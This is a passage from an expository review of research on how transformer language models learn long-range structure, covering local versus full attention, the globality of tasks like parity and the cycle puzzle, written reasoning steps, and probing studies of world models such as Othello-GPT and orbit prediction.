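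On these figures, the horizon has no fixed limit, but doubling it on WikiText takes nearly four times as much data and removes only about 17% of the excess loss. Given the uncertainty in β, the data multiple could be from about 2.9 to 4.6.

The theory assumes that the amount of data, rather than the model's size or the length of its context window, limits performance. It also assumes that the model learns to use new information within its horizon faster than the horizon grows. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this second assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens and expect it to fail for shallow networks.

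A more serious restriction is that the theory uses only pairs of tokens to determine whether a distance is useful. Some rules, such as the even-number rule for Lu and colleagues' brackets, can't be detected from pairs, so according to the theory no amount of data would reveal them. The network's design can also change how much data is needed. In a simple artificial language that Cagnetta and colleagues mention, convolutional networks learned from less data than the theory suggests, because they reuse what they learn at one position at every other position.

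The test was also small, with a largest usable horizon of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. At the WikiText rate, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 2,000, about the distance Scheibner and colleagues studied, would take some 2,700 times as much data. WikiText has only about 100 million words, so modern pretraining datasets are easily that large.

But this extrapolation is unreliable, because the correlations in WikiText weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. The web pages Scheibner and colleagues studied would also give a very different answer. When correlations are weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to their square, so if it declines as distance to the power −0.12, β is only 0.06. Doubling the distance would then take just 9% more data. That figure is for characters, not tokens, and much of the correlation may come from shared topics. Still, exponents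 measured over a few sentences aren't enough to determine how much data a model needs to learn the structure of a novel.

### Locality in the learner and in the language

If nearby patterns are easier to detect in English, a network's success with them doesn't show that it has a local bias. A better test is to change the language while keeping its total information the same. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) did this in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* by rearranging about 200,000 sentences of newspaper text. One of their rules moves the even-numbered words to the front, so "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "cat on mat the sat the". Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original, so an ideal predictor could achieve the same average loss on both versions.

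Shuffling the text changes how much the last few tokens reveal about the next one. Someya and colleagues measure this with local entropy, the conditional entropy of the next token given only a few preceding tokens. With three preceding tokens, the most thorough shuffle raised local entropy by 58%. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) on 124 versions of the text, and local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in test loss for both kinds of network.

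This is good evidence of a bias in the learner, because the best achievable loss was the same for every version. It is weaker evidence that the bias is specifically towards locality. Many of the shuffles used a different arrangement for each sentence length or for each part of the sentence, so the resulting languages also took longer to describe. They would therefore have been harder to learn even for a learner with only a bias towards short descriptions.

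A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Someya and colleagues generated 225 artificial languages from random automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states and produce a symbol at each move. They could calculate the minimum possible loss for each language exactly. Both kinds of network again ended up further above that minimum when local entropy was higher. The researchers describe their results as correlational and note that such automata represent only a limited range of languages.

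Both kinds of network had trouble with the same languages, even though only the transformer can compare two distant tokens directly, so the difficulty probably doesn't come only from how far information has to travel. It may come partly from how networks learn from limited data. Shuffling moves useful clues further away, and Cagnetta and colleagues argue that more distant clues generally take more data to find. Someya and colleagues used only about 5 million tokens of newspaper text and didn't test whether more would close the gap.

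English had lower local entropy than any of the rearranged versions, possibly because people have limited memory and languages have developed to keep closely related words near each other. A learner with a local bias is then well suited to ordinary language, as a convolutional network is to the Game of Life. The bias would cause more trouble with a computer program or a legal argument in which one line depends on a definition a hundred pages earlier.

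### How much global reading recent models keep

Developers have in effect tested this by restricting most of a model's layers to nearby tokens. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counts 27 models that mix local and full attention in a gallery of 101, though several belong to the same family. His *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives the common ratio as five local layers to each full-attention layer, though some developers use three.

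Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an especially local design. In the larger of its two models, 60 of the 70 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, although the model accepts up to a million. Stacking these local layers extends the model's reach, as it does with convolutional layers, but each adds at most 127 tokens, so all 60 together can reach back at most 7,620 tokens. Information from further back has to come through the ten full-attention layers.

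An earlier report, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), compares this arrangement with full attention in every layer, using 32-billion-parameter models trained in the same way. The model with 128-token windows did at least as well as the full-attention model on all four long-context tests. On GSM-Infinite, which tests reasoning over long inputs, it scored 17.3 against 12.3. It also averaged 46.3 against 42.4 on three sets of difficult mathematics, programming and science problems.

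The windowed model needed an adjustment that lets attention give every token little or no weight. Without it, the model did worse than full attention on most of the general tests. Xiaomi mentions this adjustment only for the windowed versions, so the adjustment may account for some of their advantage.

Increasing the window from 128 to 512 tokens lowered the score on MRCR, another long-context test, from 34.4 to 19.6. Xiaomi hypothesizes that a small window forces the local layers to focus on local structure and leaves distant connections to the full-attention layers, while a larger window makes this division less clear. The company warns that the results may depend on its set-up.

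Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found more direct evidence for a similar explanation. They trained small models with up to about half a billion parameters, most of which alternated full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. Some of these lighter layers attended only to a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and others kept a running summary of the text. All the designs had nearly the same ordinary loss, but some learned to use long contexts faster than others, and the models with 2,048-token windows were the slowest.

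Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". A large window usually contains enough information to predict the next token, so training does less to make the full-attention layers use text outside the window. With enough training, all the designs reached similar long-context performance. When the researchers limited the full-attention layers of the trained models to about 2,000 tokens, that performance dropped sharply, whereas limiting the other layers made little difference. In these models, at least, relying on nearby text delayed long-range learning but didn't prevent it.

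The division of labour between layers is imperfect. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that full-attention layers in mixed models give a larger share of their attention to recent tokens than such layers do in ordinary transformers. More full attention also doesn't always help with long contexts. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose other layers read summaries of earlier text. Raising the share of full attention to half improved the model's mathematical reasoning but made it worse at retrieving information from long inputs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which combines full attention with recurrent layers, reports that full attention in a quarter of the layers gave the best balance, though the exact proportion mattered less than having a mixture.

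These results suggest that predicting text depends mostly on nearby text, and that a model needs only a few layers with access to the whole input. Long-range information still matters, since Qiao and colleagues' models did much worse without it. Developers also use these designs mainly to save computation, and many of the tests measure only whether a model can find a few facts in a long input. A model could do that very well and still fail on a problem that requires combining hundreds of distant facts at once.

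## Problems that need many parts of the input at once, and the effect of writing out steps

Some problems stay hard even when a network can attend to every token, because the answer depends on many tokens together and no small group of them provides any information about it. One example is the ring puzzle mentioned at the start, which Abbe and colleagues call the cycle task. They designed it to find out how many pieces of information a transformer can learn to combine.

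### One ring or two

The network receives a shuffled list of links between 2n points, followed by the names of two of the points. In half the puzzles, the links form one ring with the named points on opposite sides. In the other half, they form two rings of n points, with one named point in each. The network has to determine whether a path connects the named points. A person would start at one of them and follow the links until reaching the other or returning to the start.

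With n = 7, there are 14 links. In a single ring, each link has a partner directly opposite, which makes seven pairs. If you swap the points that the two links in any pair lead to, the ring splits into two rings of seven, with a named point in each. If you have read only six links, at least one pair is completely unread. Its links could lead either way, so what you have read fits both answers equally well. The same argument works for any n, so no set of n − 1 links gives any information about the answer.

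Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters from scratch on this task, giving them only the final answers to learn from. Each training iteration used 512 new puzzles. The number of iterations needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The 10-million-parameter model failed from n = 7 onwards, even after 100,000 iterations, or about 51 million puzzles.

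The puzzles used rings because less regular graphs allow shortcuts. On graphs with 24 points and 24 random links, a transformer got about 80% of the answers right. It had mostly learned to check whether any link left the first point and any link arrived at the second, a rule that gets about 82% right without tracing a path. On graphs made only of rings, where that check is useless, the same network did no better than chance.

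### Globality degree

Abbe and colleagues measure this kind of difficulty by the globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that together give a usable clue to the answer, for someone who also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], token counts of X; Y) ≥ n^(−c)

Here X is the input, X[S] is the tokens at the chosen positions, Y is the answer, I is mutual information and c is a constant. The information about Y may shrink as the input grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Token counts don't add to the globality degree because a transformer that ignores position in effect averages its input, and the average reveals the counts. The cycle task has a globality degree of at least n.

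A problem can depend on every input and still have a low degree. For example, the result of a vote among 1,001 people depends on all of them, but a single random ballot predicts the winner about 51.3% of the time. Training can build on this slight advantage over guessing, because a network that uses the majority of three ballots does better still. In the cycle task, however, learning to combine a few links does not improve the network's predictions, much as in the star-graph task.

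### The proof and the conjecture

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved only that efficient learning fails when the degree grows with the input, and only for a variant of the cycle task in which the points form either one ring of 3n points or three rings of n points each.

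In this variant, the input is a series of n blocks, each of which connects three points to the next three. Each block therefore works like a shuffle of three cards, and the answer depends on whether all n shuffles, done in order, return the cards to their starting positions. The network starts with random weights and random codes for each position, so it has no initial information about the order of the blocks. The task would be equally hard to learn with the blocks in any other order. But the right answers for different orders are almost unrelated, so no adjustment to the weights can help with more than a tiny fraction of the orders. Training therefore goes almost exactly as it would if the answers were random, and any advantage over guessing is at most a polynomial in n times 2^(−n/12).

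This bound becomes tiny for large n, but the proof doesn't establish how large n has to be. The proof covers networks of any polynomial size and assumes gradient descent on all possible inputs, or on very large batches, with limits on the size of the updates and the precision of the weights. It also assumes that every token can attend to every other, whereas language models use a mask that hides later tokens. Abbe and colleagues expect that such a mask, or a well-chosen way of encoding position, could make some tasks of higher globality learnable. But the cycle task was still hard in their experiments, which used a mask.

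For language models, the theorem's most important assumption is probably that the network starts from random weights, so it doesn't cover a network that has already learned something useful from other text. Training on easier puzzles can also help. When Abbe and colleagues mixed puzzles of every size from n = 2 to n = 7, the network began to learn the largest size within 30,000 iterations. This is consistent with the theory, because including easy puzzles lowers the mixture's globality degree. Ordinary text also contains easy and hard versions of many problems.

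A transformer with enough layers can still represent the solution. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough to decide whether two points are connected in arbitrarily large graphs. But the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. One layer can find the point two links ahead of each point, the next can use this to find the point four links ahead, and so on. Twenty doublings cover about a million links, and the largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers. For inputs of realistic length, the question is therefore whether gradient descent can find the solution.

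### Functions that change with every bit

Parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, is a second example of this gap. If only a hidden subset of k bits counts, where k is at most half the string's length, then any k − 1 of those bits reveal nothing about the answer, and the globality degree is k. If the whole string counts, the number of 1s determines the answer, and the degree is low. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some transformer could learn whole-string parity by ignoring the order of the bits and memorising the answer for each possible number of 1s. In practice, transformers have had persistent trouble with whole-string parity on long strings, while older recurrent networks learn it easily.

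*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this difficulty using average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would individually change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For the parity of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101, because every flip changes the answer. For a majority vote among 101 bits, it is about 8, because a single flip matters only when the vote is close. If the answer is just the first bit, it is 1.

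Attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens is an average, so flipping one bit changes the result by only about a thousandth. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that change until it reverses the answer. It can do this with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, but this also amplifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of its input, even minute random changes to its weights will substantially alter its output on long enough inputs. Other researchers had already built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but such solutions are isolated, because networks with slightly different weights usually compute something much less sensitive.

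Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and then disturbing the weights of those that succeeded. Networks trained on parity became more fragile as the strings got longer, while those trained on less sensitive functions hardly did. In another test, they gave transformers part of the table for a random function of 10 bits and had them fill in the rest. The completed tables were less sensitive than the true ones, so the networks had an inductive bias towards functions whose output few single-bit changes would flip, which are "local" in the sense of depending on few inputs.

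The proof describes where the solutions lie but doesn't directly show that training will miss them. It also concerns networks without a mask, in the limit of very long inputs. The bias may often be useful, since changing one word of a restaurant review rarely turns praise into criticism. But it is a handicap for exact calculation, where one wrong digit can change everything after it.

### Three ways to use a scratchpad

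Written steps can turn one hard problem into many easy ones. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, a network can write whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0), giving 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends on only two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is, and their trained networks showed little fragility even at about 300 bits. With such steps, Abbe and colleagues' transformers learned to compute the parity of the first 200 bits in strings of 400. In the cycle task, writing out the path while following it lowers the globality degree to 3, and training remained easy as n grew.

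In those experiments, the training data included the correct steps. Abbe and colleagues also considered a network that can write anything in its scratchpad and is scored only on its final answer. They proved that, under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, a scratchpad of any polynomial length doesn't help with their three-ring variant. The reason is similar. A network that starts at random has no successes from which to learn which notes were useful, so the scratchpad doesn't help until the network knows roughly what to write.

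A network trained on written-out steps can still fail when a problem needs more steps than its training examples did. In one test, every puzzle had 24 points, but the training paths took 6 steps and the test paths took 12. The network solved the training puzzles but failed on the longer paths. It had learned to write paths of a particular length, even though each step of a longer path was the same operation.

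Abbe and colleagues' remedy is an inductive scratchpad, which breaks the work into states. When the network writes a new state, it can use only the question and the previous state, and its position numbering restarts. It therefore has to learn a single rule for getting from one state to the next. A network trained this way solved the 12-step paths. On parity, networks trained on up to 30 bits worked on up to 50 or 55, depending on the random start. On addition, training on up to 10 digits was enough for 18 with one format, and training on up to 4 was enough for 26 with another that needed stranger-looking inputs. These are good results for small networks, but the researchers supplied much of the structure, since they had to decide what each state should contain and add random spaces or characters to the inputs.

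### Why local training data can make steps useful

A model can also learn steps from text that wasn't written as a worked solution. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopaedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps no page connects France with an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can answer using two associations it has often seen.

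The same reasoning works with probabilities. If B carries all of A's influence on C, then

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A)

If C depends on A only through B, and P(B | A) = 0.8, P(C | B) = 0.9 and P(C | not B) = 0.2, then P(C | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, even if A and C never appear together in the data.

Prystawski and colleagues tested this on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 direct influences between them. For each world, they trained a small transformer by next-token prediction on a million samples. Each sample listed the values of one variable and some of its near neighbours. For 25 strongly related pairs, they never put both variables in the same sample, and then asked the model to predict one from the other.

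When the model had to answer immediately, its estimates mostly reflected how common each value was overall. When it could first write down values for other variables it chose, the average of its estimates over ten attempts was much closer to the true probabilities. Writing down values for irrelevant variables didn't help. On 70% of its attempts, the model wrote down a set of variables that accounted for the whole connection between the two variables in question, though nobody had trained it to do this.

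The benefit of writing out intermediate steps depended on each training sample showing a small group of closely related variables. If each sample showed nearly all the variables, writing down intermediate ones made no substantial difference. If the samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model never learned reliable links to chain together. Training on local data was also more efficient. With intermediate steps, the model trained this way came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all the variables together, including the pairs used for testing, needed over three times as much training to do as well without intermediate steps.

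Training on local text, where each document covers a few related things, doesn't necessarily limit a model to local conclusions. In this experiment, the model learned both the links and how to chain them from prediction alone. However, the worlds were very simple, and every step was the same kind of statement as the training text. Parity is different because a model has to know to write down a running count.

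### Who supplies the steps

Abbe and colleagues point out that anyone who can work out the correct steps for every training example hardly needs the network. They see two exceptions. The steps might take a lot of computation, so that people want a network to take over the job, or the data might already contain explanations. They suspect the second case isn't common.

This may be too pessimistic for a language model. Textbooks, worked solutions and forum answers contain many explanations written in steps, because human readers also struggle to combine many things at once. But writers leave out whatever they expect the reader to fill in, and they often publish a result without the working.

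How many missing steps a model can fill in probably varies from task to task. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this for parity by training transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and leaving out some of the running totals. The networks succeeded when the text gave at least about one total for every three bits. Replacing the totals with rows of dots, which give a network extra computation but no intermediate results, helped much less.

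They also proved that, in a simplified transformer where each attention head attends to only one position, the number of written steps needed to compute parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. The same holds for multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. Real attention can combine many positions, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Still, it suggests that a short explanation won't always give a transformer enough steps, even if the explanation is correct and clear to a person.

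Ordinary text is therefore likely to teach the steps of procedures that people write down and explain to each other, such as long division or tracing a bug through a program. It is a poor source of steps for work that people do in their heads or leave to a computer. Developers can fill some of these gaps by training on synthetic text or by rewarding a model for steps that lead to right answers. The theorem about unsupervised scratchpads doesn't rule out the second method for a pretrained model, because such a model doesn't start from random weights and may already write useful steps some of the time.

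### Whether more data or larger models remove the limits

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of something as it changes, like the position in a chess game after each move. Parity is the simplest case, with two states. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) used over 200,000 training runs to measure how many examples different networks need to learn such tasks. It tested the networks on the same range of input lengths as in training, so failure to cope with longer inputs can't explain the results.

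An LSTM (a recurrent network) trained only on final answers learned the parity of strings of up to 20 bits from 64 examples. A six-layer transformer trained the same way didn't learn it with any amount of data tested. When it was trained to write running totals after the string, the transformer needed 744 examples.

Recurrent networks did best when they could give the running total after reading each number. On a harder task, adding as many as 20 numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 5, an LSTM that gave totals as it read needed 80 examples. The transformer needed about 1,700 when it wrote the totals at the end, and about 2 million when it had to give them as it read.

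Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks are built. A recurrent network has to update its state at each step, so it learns one rule and uses it at every length. A transformer can recalculate everything from the whole input, and it seems to learn a separate method for each length. With the steps written at the end, a single transformer trained on all lengths from 2 to 10 needed about three and a half times as many examples as separate transformers for each length needed in total.

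This result counts against transformers more than against neural networks in general. But recurrent networks train more slowly and have limited memory, and the LSTM did worse than the transformer when it had to write out all the totals after reading the numbers. The networks were small and were trained from scratch, so the study doesn't show how much a large pretrained model would need.

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested pretrained models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on copying and look-up tasks. For these tasks, an existing theory predicts whether a transformer that has learned from short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. The theory predicts that copying will carry over to longer text only if no token repeats, because a repeated token doesn't identify which place in the original the model has reached.

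The larger models copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, with or without repeats. On Latin-style filler text of about 500 tokens, they made occasional mistakes, nearly always starting at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places, which fits the theory. Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. It kept perfect accuracy on the tasks that are safe according to the theory and lost accuracy on the rest.

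They conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities but doesn't overcome the architecture's basic limits on length. The fine-tuning result supports this for one fairly small model. They leave open whether the limits matter in practice for larger models, since a model trained on very long inputs may seldom be given a longer one. Their tasks also don't test globality, because each copied token depends on only a few others.

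Abbe and colleagues ran a more direct test on the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave each model a shuffled list of comparisons, such as "Omar is taller than Sara", and asked about two people the list didn't compare directly. With 3n + 2 people, the answer required combining at least n + 1 comparisons. GPT-3.5 barely beat chance even at n = 1, though it was free to reason first. GPT-4 did much better, and when it was right it had often begun by listing everyone in order of height. When told to answer only yes or no, GPT-4 was close to chance for every n above 1. Despite its greater scale, it couldn't combine the comparisons in a single step, but it could write out a suitable procedure without being shown one. GPT-4 was also trained further after pretraining, so we can't tell from this test which stage taught it to make the list.

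## Whether trained predictors model the process behind their data or rely on shortcuts

GPT-4's list of people by height was visible in its output, but most of what a network computes is not. A model that predicts well might represent the process that produced its data, as the argument from compression suggests, or it might rely on a large collection of shortcuts that usually give the same answers. Researchers try to tell which by examining the network's internal activity and by testing it where shortcuts should fail.

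### A board recovered from lists of moves

At each layer, a network turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain that information. The network might not use it, so researchers also edit the activations until the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

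Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. A legal move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so which moves are legal depends on which discs earlier moves have flipped. The main version of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The researchers did not give it the rules or the layout of the board.

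On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, against about 26% in an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change one disc and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. A model that had only stored familiar positions would have no match for these boards, so this is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board.

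That probe was itself a small neural network. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white. Linear probes for this classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

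Other networks also show this result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy.

### Probabilities over hidden states

In Othello the moves determine the board, but a reader of ordinary text often has to guess at the situation behind it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues worked out what an ideal predictor would represent when it can't be certain, then looked for this in trained transformers.

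One of their examples is a source that outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. A predictor that starts partway through gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third. If the first symbol it reads is 1, this could be the fixed 1 or a random bit that came out as 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So there is a two-thirds chance that the next symbol is the random bit. If the next symbol is also 1, that second 1 must be the random bit, and a 0 has to follow.

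Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state, and it contains more than a prediction of the next token. The predictor gives 0 and 1 equal chances both before reading anything and after reading 0 and then 1, but in the second case it can also predict with certainty that the symbol after next will be 0. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this information and do worse one step later, so a loss that scores one token at a time rewards the network for keeping it.

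With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one source with three states and three symbols, the theory predicts that these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from this source and found a flat slice of its 64-dimensional activations that closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs they hadn't used to find the slice. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so their method couldn't produce just any shape they wanted.

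Another source wrote two random bits, followed by a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. No two of its symbols are correlated, so Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, which is based on pairs of tokens, can't account for this kind of rule, but the transformer still learned it. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

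These sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A language model has far fewer activations than there are situations a text could describe, so it would have to compress its beliefs, and nobody has worked out what it would discard. Shai and colleagues also didn't test how the network uses the beliefs they found in it. Their theory describes perfect predictors, but a network can predict very well without being perfect.

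### How little nearly perfect prediction proves

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They proved that a model has recovered all the rules if, in every situation, it allows exactly the legal next tokens. But a model can nearly meet this condition without having learned anything about the state of the world.

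Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Checking only the next move misses this failure because two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in what they allow much later. Vafa and colleagues therefore check longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether, when two histories lead to different states, the model accepts some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

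They applied these tests to transformers trained to give directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A model trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of its routes for new journeys were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time. But the model passed the compression test for only 10% of states, and its distinction scores were 35% and 20%.

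Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street maps implied by the models' routes. They used real streets wherever possible, but the maps still contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as a model's own errors, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors alone evidently don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

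When the researchers forced detours on the shortest-route model by making it take its least likely legal turn at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With detours at 10% of steps, it fell to 6%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1% rate about two thirds of routes would have had no detour. On that estimate, nearly every route with a detour failed.

The compression test is strict. A pair of histories fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one history but not the other, and a turn counts as acceptable only if the model gives it a probability above 1%. A model trained on shortest routes also unsurprisingly does badly after a pointless turn, because its training data contained none and its loss did not reward learning a map that works everywhere. The failures are real, but they occur outside the data the model had learned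 to predict.

Large language models showed a similar inconsistency. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues determined the whole arrangement. Vafa and colleagues then gave it different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. Its answers were the same across the sets for every statement tested in only 21% of cases.

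### Partial rules in Othello

Othello-GPT did very well on the same tests when trained on random games, with a compression score of 98%, but a version trained on championship games scored 0%. When 10% of its moves were replaced with random legal ones, the championship version completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games. So the best-known example of a world model depends heavily on the training data.

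Even the version trained on random games doesn't seem to use a single method. If it first worked out the board and then found the legal moves, the full board should be readable in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues often found the reverse in the second half of the game. They suggest that simpler rules, such as checking what surrounds an empty square, may be enough once the board has filled up. But editing the board representation still changed the model's moves late in the game, so the model probably uses more than one method at once.

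In an analysis on the LessWrong forum, jylin04 and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", or many partial rules, instead of a coherent world model (cited in Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). This doesn't contradict the earlier probing results, because a network could use many partial rules to work out the state of the board and then use that state to choose its moves.

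In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues test whether a model can apply what it has learned to new tasks by fine-tuning it on a few examples of a new task and seeing how it generalises. An Othello model that organises its inputs by board position should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the Othello models did this only partly. They were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one model to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. It seems to have learned as much about the board as its original task required.

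The paper also contains evidence that this knowledge is useful on other tasks. A transformer already trained on Othello moves learned to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without that training.

### Orbits without gravity

In the main experiment of the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The team then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy for a model that already used Newton's law.

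The model's force predictions were poor. To find out what rule the predictions followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

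That comparison was somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer couldn't have inferred the mass from the positions. This explains only part of the failure, since the transformer also did badly when the researchers rescaled the forces so that mass no longer mattered, and when they used two bodies of similar mass.

A better explanation is that the training task didn't require Newton's law. The simulations ignored the planets' gravitational pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A model could predict the orbits perfectly by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did before Newton.

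Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested this explanation and first found another problem. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, its representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the model had learned only a rough map of where the bins lay (R² = 0.86), so it couldn't accurately calculate distances, on which the force of gravity depends.

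Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict positions as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the earlier positions so the models would learn to tolerate errors in their own predictions. When a model received 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998) but the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). When it received only two, the probes recovered the force more accurately (R² = 0.999) than the shape (about 0.9).

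The equations of motion suggest why. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the position and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The two visible positions give the first two terms, so the network only has to compute the acceleration. Strictly limiting the network to local information led it to the more fundamental law, which is a good counterexample to the idea that a preference for local structure always hides general principles.

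However, the models with long contexts predicted better over many steps, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't test whether either kind of model could handle an unfamiliar physical situation, though they speculated that the Newtonian one would.

### Right answers that depend on how likely the text is

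In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of next-token prediction in the mistakes that language models make. They chose tasks with exactly one right answer, so how probable that answer is as text shouldn't matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

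Models also did worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into an unusual form that was no more complicated. McCoy and colleagues found such effects across five models and 11 tasks.

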